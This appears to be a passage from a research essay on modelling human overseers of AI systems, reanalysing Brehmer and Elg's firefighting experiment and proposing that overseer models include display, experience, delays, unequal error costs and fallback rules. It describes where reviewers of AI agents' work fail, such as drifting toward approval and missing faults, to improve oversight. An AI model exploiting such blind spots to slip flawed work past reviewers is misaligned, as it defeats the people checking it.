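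How hard it is to oversee a solution depends on what the overseer has to confirm. To check that a tour of 20 points is under 100 km, someone adds 20 distances. To check that it is the shortest, they have to rule out every other tour, and nobody knows a way to do that quickly in all cases. The knapsack experiment showed that people often can't tell whether a solution is the best one either. Planning with a hidden state is even harder to check. Unless NP and PSPACE are the same, a quick checker can't always confirm from a short written argument that a good plan exists. The second debater is meant to help in the cases where such an argument isn't enough.

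Theorists also mean something different by "quickly". They class reading a program line by line among the easiest problems, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the program's length. But a person who spends ten seconds on each line needs nearly three hours to read 1,000 lines.

Checking a control action usually requires the same understanding as choosing it. A supervisor approving an order for 13 cases of beer needs to know how much is already on its way, which players of the beer game neglect. Bainbridge's plant operators and the developers who reviewed AI agents' code had similar trouble.

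The premise is therefore sound where the overseer can compare the result with a clear standard in a few steps they understand, but doubtful where the consequences come late or the overseer has to discover what the standard should be. Nobody seems to have directly measured the difference between controlling and overseeing in experiments on dynamic systems. A researcher could do so by giving half the participants a microworld to control and the other half a mix of someone else's good and bad decisions to approve or reject.

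### Testing the noisy-rational model on fires

Brehmer and Elg's firefighting experiment can be used to test the noisy-rational model. They did not do this themselves, so the inference below is new, drawn from their published figures.

One group of students practised on fires that mostly needed two units, and another on fires that mostly needed one. Both groups then faced the same mix of test fires. A noisy-rational model with a single β for everybody predicts that both groups would send two units equally often, because the payoffs for sending one or two units to a given fire were the same for both. At best, such a model can predict the average of the two groups.

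| Practice fires | Test fire needs | Students sent two units | Noisy-rational, fixed payoffs | With a learned expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit | Two units | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Mostly one-unit | Two units | 73% | 83% | 72% |
| Mostly two-unit | One unit | 49% | 33% | 48% |
| Mostly one-unit | One unit | 16% | 33% | 17% |

On one-unit fires, the model's predictions are off by about 16 percentage points for both groups. Each of the 46 students had 15 test fires of this kind, so a gap between 49% and 16% is unlikely to be due to chance.

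Giving each group its own β doesn't help. The students who had practised on two-unit fires would have to be much less reliable than the others when a fire needed one unit and more reliable when it needed two, which a single β can't produce.

The last column comes from a model that adds a *learned expectation*, a preference for sending two units that depends on practice. Practising mostly on two-unit fires made the odds of students sending two units to a one-unit fire about five times as high (0.96 to 1, against 0.19 to 1), and the odds of sending two units to a two-unit fire about four times as high. Using a single factor of 4.6 for both reproduces all four results to within about a percentage point. The model has three adjustable numbers for four results, so the close fit is weak evidence by itself. There is stronger support for the finding that fixed payoffs fail to explain the results.

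During practice, two-unit fires outnumbered one-unit fires by 4 to 1 for one group, and the ratio was reversed for the other. A student who took those proportions fully into account, and sent two units exactly as often as two seemed necessary, would have shown a factor of 16. The students' choices shifted in the right direction, but only about half as far on the logarithmic scale that the formula uses.

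A second addition is that some errors have worse consequences than others. Averaged over both kinds of practice and both kinds of fire, the odds still favoured two units by about 1.5 to 1. This fits the caution that Brehmer and Elg called "better safe than sorry".

Defenders of the noisy-rational model can reply that it never required fixed payoffs. A student who isn't sure what a fire needs should weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, and practice changes those probabilities. This reply is fair and amounts to the same repair, but the model then needs a theory of where people's beliefs come from. Instance-based learning is one such theory. It would produce the expectation from the 60 remembered practice fires, and it predicts that the effect would shrink gradually if the students then practised with an even mix, whereas a fixed preference for two units would not change.

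### The case for simple models

The noisy-rational model is still used for good reasons. It has only one adjustable number, which can be estimated from a few choices. Thirty yes-or-no decisions are far too few to fit a detailed theory of one person's memory, since they determine a rate near 50% only to within about 18 percentage points. The formula is easy to compute, even when an AI system has to consider thousands of possible goals. It also applies to video clips, essays and driving routes, whereas Fum and Stocco's five rules apply only to the sugar factory.

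Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that small mistakes in an AI system's model of a person can, in the worst case, lead it to badly wrong conclusions about what the person wants. But they also found conditions under which the error in those conclusions grows only in proportion to the mistake in the model.

The fire data show the drawback of this generality. A model that leaves out practice will predict well only while everyone's practice stays the same. Designers of oversight need predictions for when it changes, such as what reviewers will do after months in which nearly all the code they saw was fine. The fire experiment suggests they will be readier to approve a doubtful change. A noisy-rational model fitted in the first week cannot represent this shift.

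A model of a person should probably be as detailed as its purpose requires. Assuming that people's errors are random is reasonable for learning which of two essays most people prefer, but not for estimating which faults a reviewer will miss, because an AI system's mistakes may be concentrated exactly where the reviewer's are. A model can use more than one number without being a complete theory of the mind. The repaired fire model, for example, describes a whole group with three.

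### What a model of an overseer should include

The evidence from microworlds, control rooms and interviews points to five additions:

- *The display.* A model should start from what the overseer can see. In the juggling game, a better display of the score was enough to improve people's play considerably. Mitchell and colleagues complain that AI agents present their work on their own terms, in quantities that no overseer can absorb, and argue that a person in the loop is useful only if they can see into it independently.
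- *Experience.* This means the mix of cases the overseer has met, how recent they were, and whether the overseer learned of any mistakes. *CoAX* (2026) does part of this for people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions, by combining remembered examples with the reasoning strategies that people used in an earlier study.
- *Delays.* Dead time, time constants and information delays need separate terms, because people cope better with delays they can see than with delays they have to infer. For a reviewer, the most important delay may be the months before a missed fault comes to light.
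- *Unequal costs of errors.* The costs should be the ones the overseer feels. A developer who rejects good work loses an hour today, while the cost of approving bad work may fall on someone else next year. Such a developer may lean towards approval as firmly as Brehmer and Elg's students leaned towards sending two units.
- *Fallback rules.* When nothing similar comes to mind, people use a rule of thumb, and the model should say which. Some developers simply trusted the agent in unfamiliar territory. A model that has them guess at random there would predict that they reject about half of its work.

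Holt and Osman suggest judging human performance against models like these instead of the mathematical optimum. Applied to oversight, this would mean comparing a reviewer who catches 60% of planted faults with a simulated reviewer who has the same screen, practice and time. If the simulated reviewer also catches about 60%, better training in the same conditions is unlikely to help much, and the developer would do better to change the conditions.
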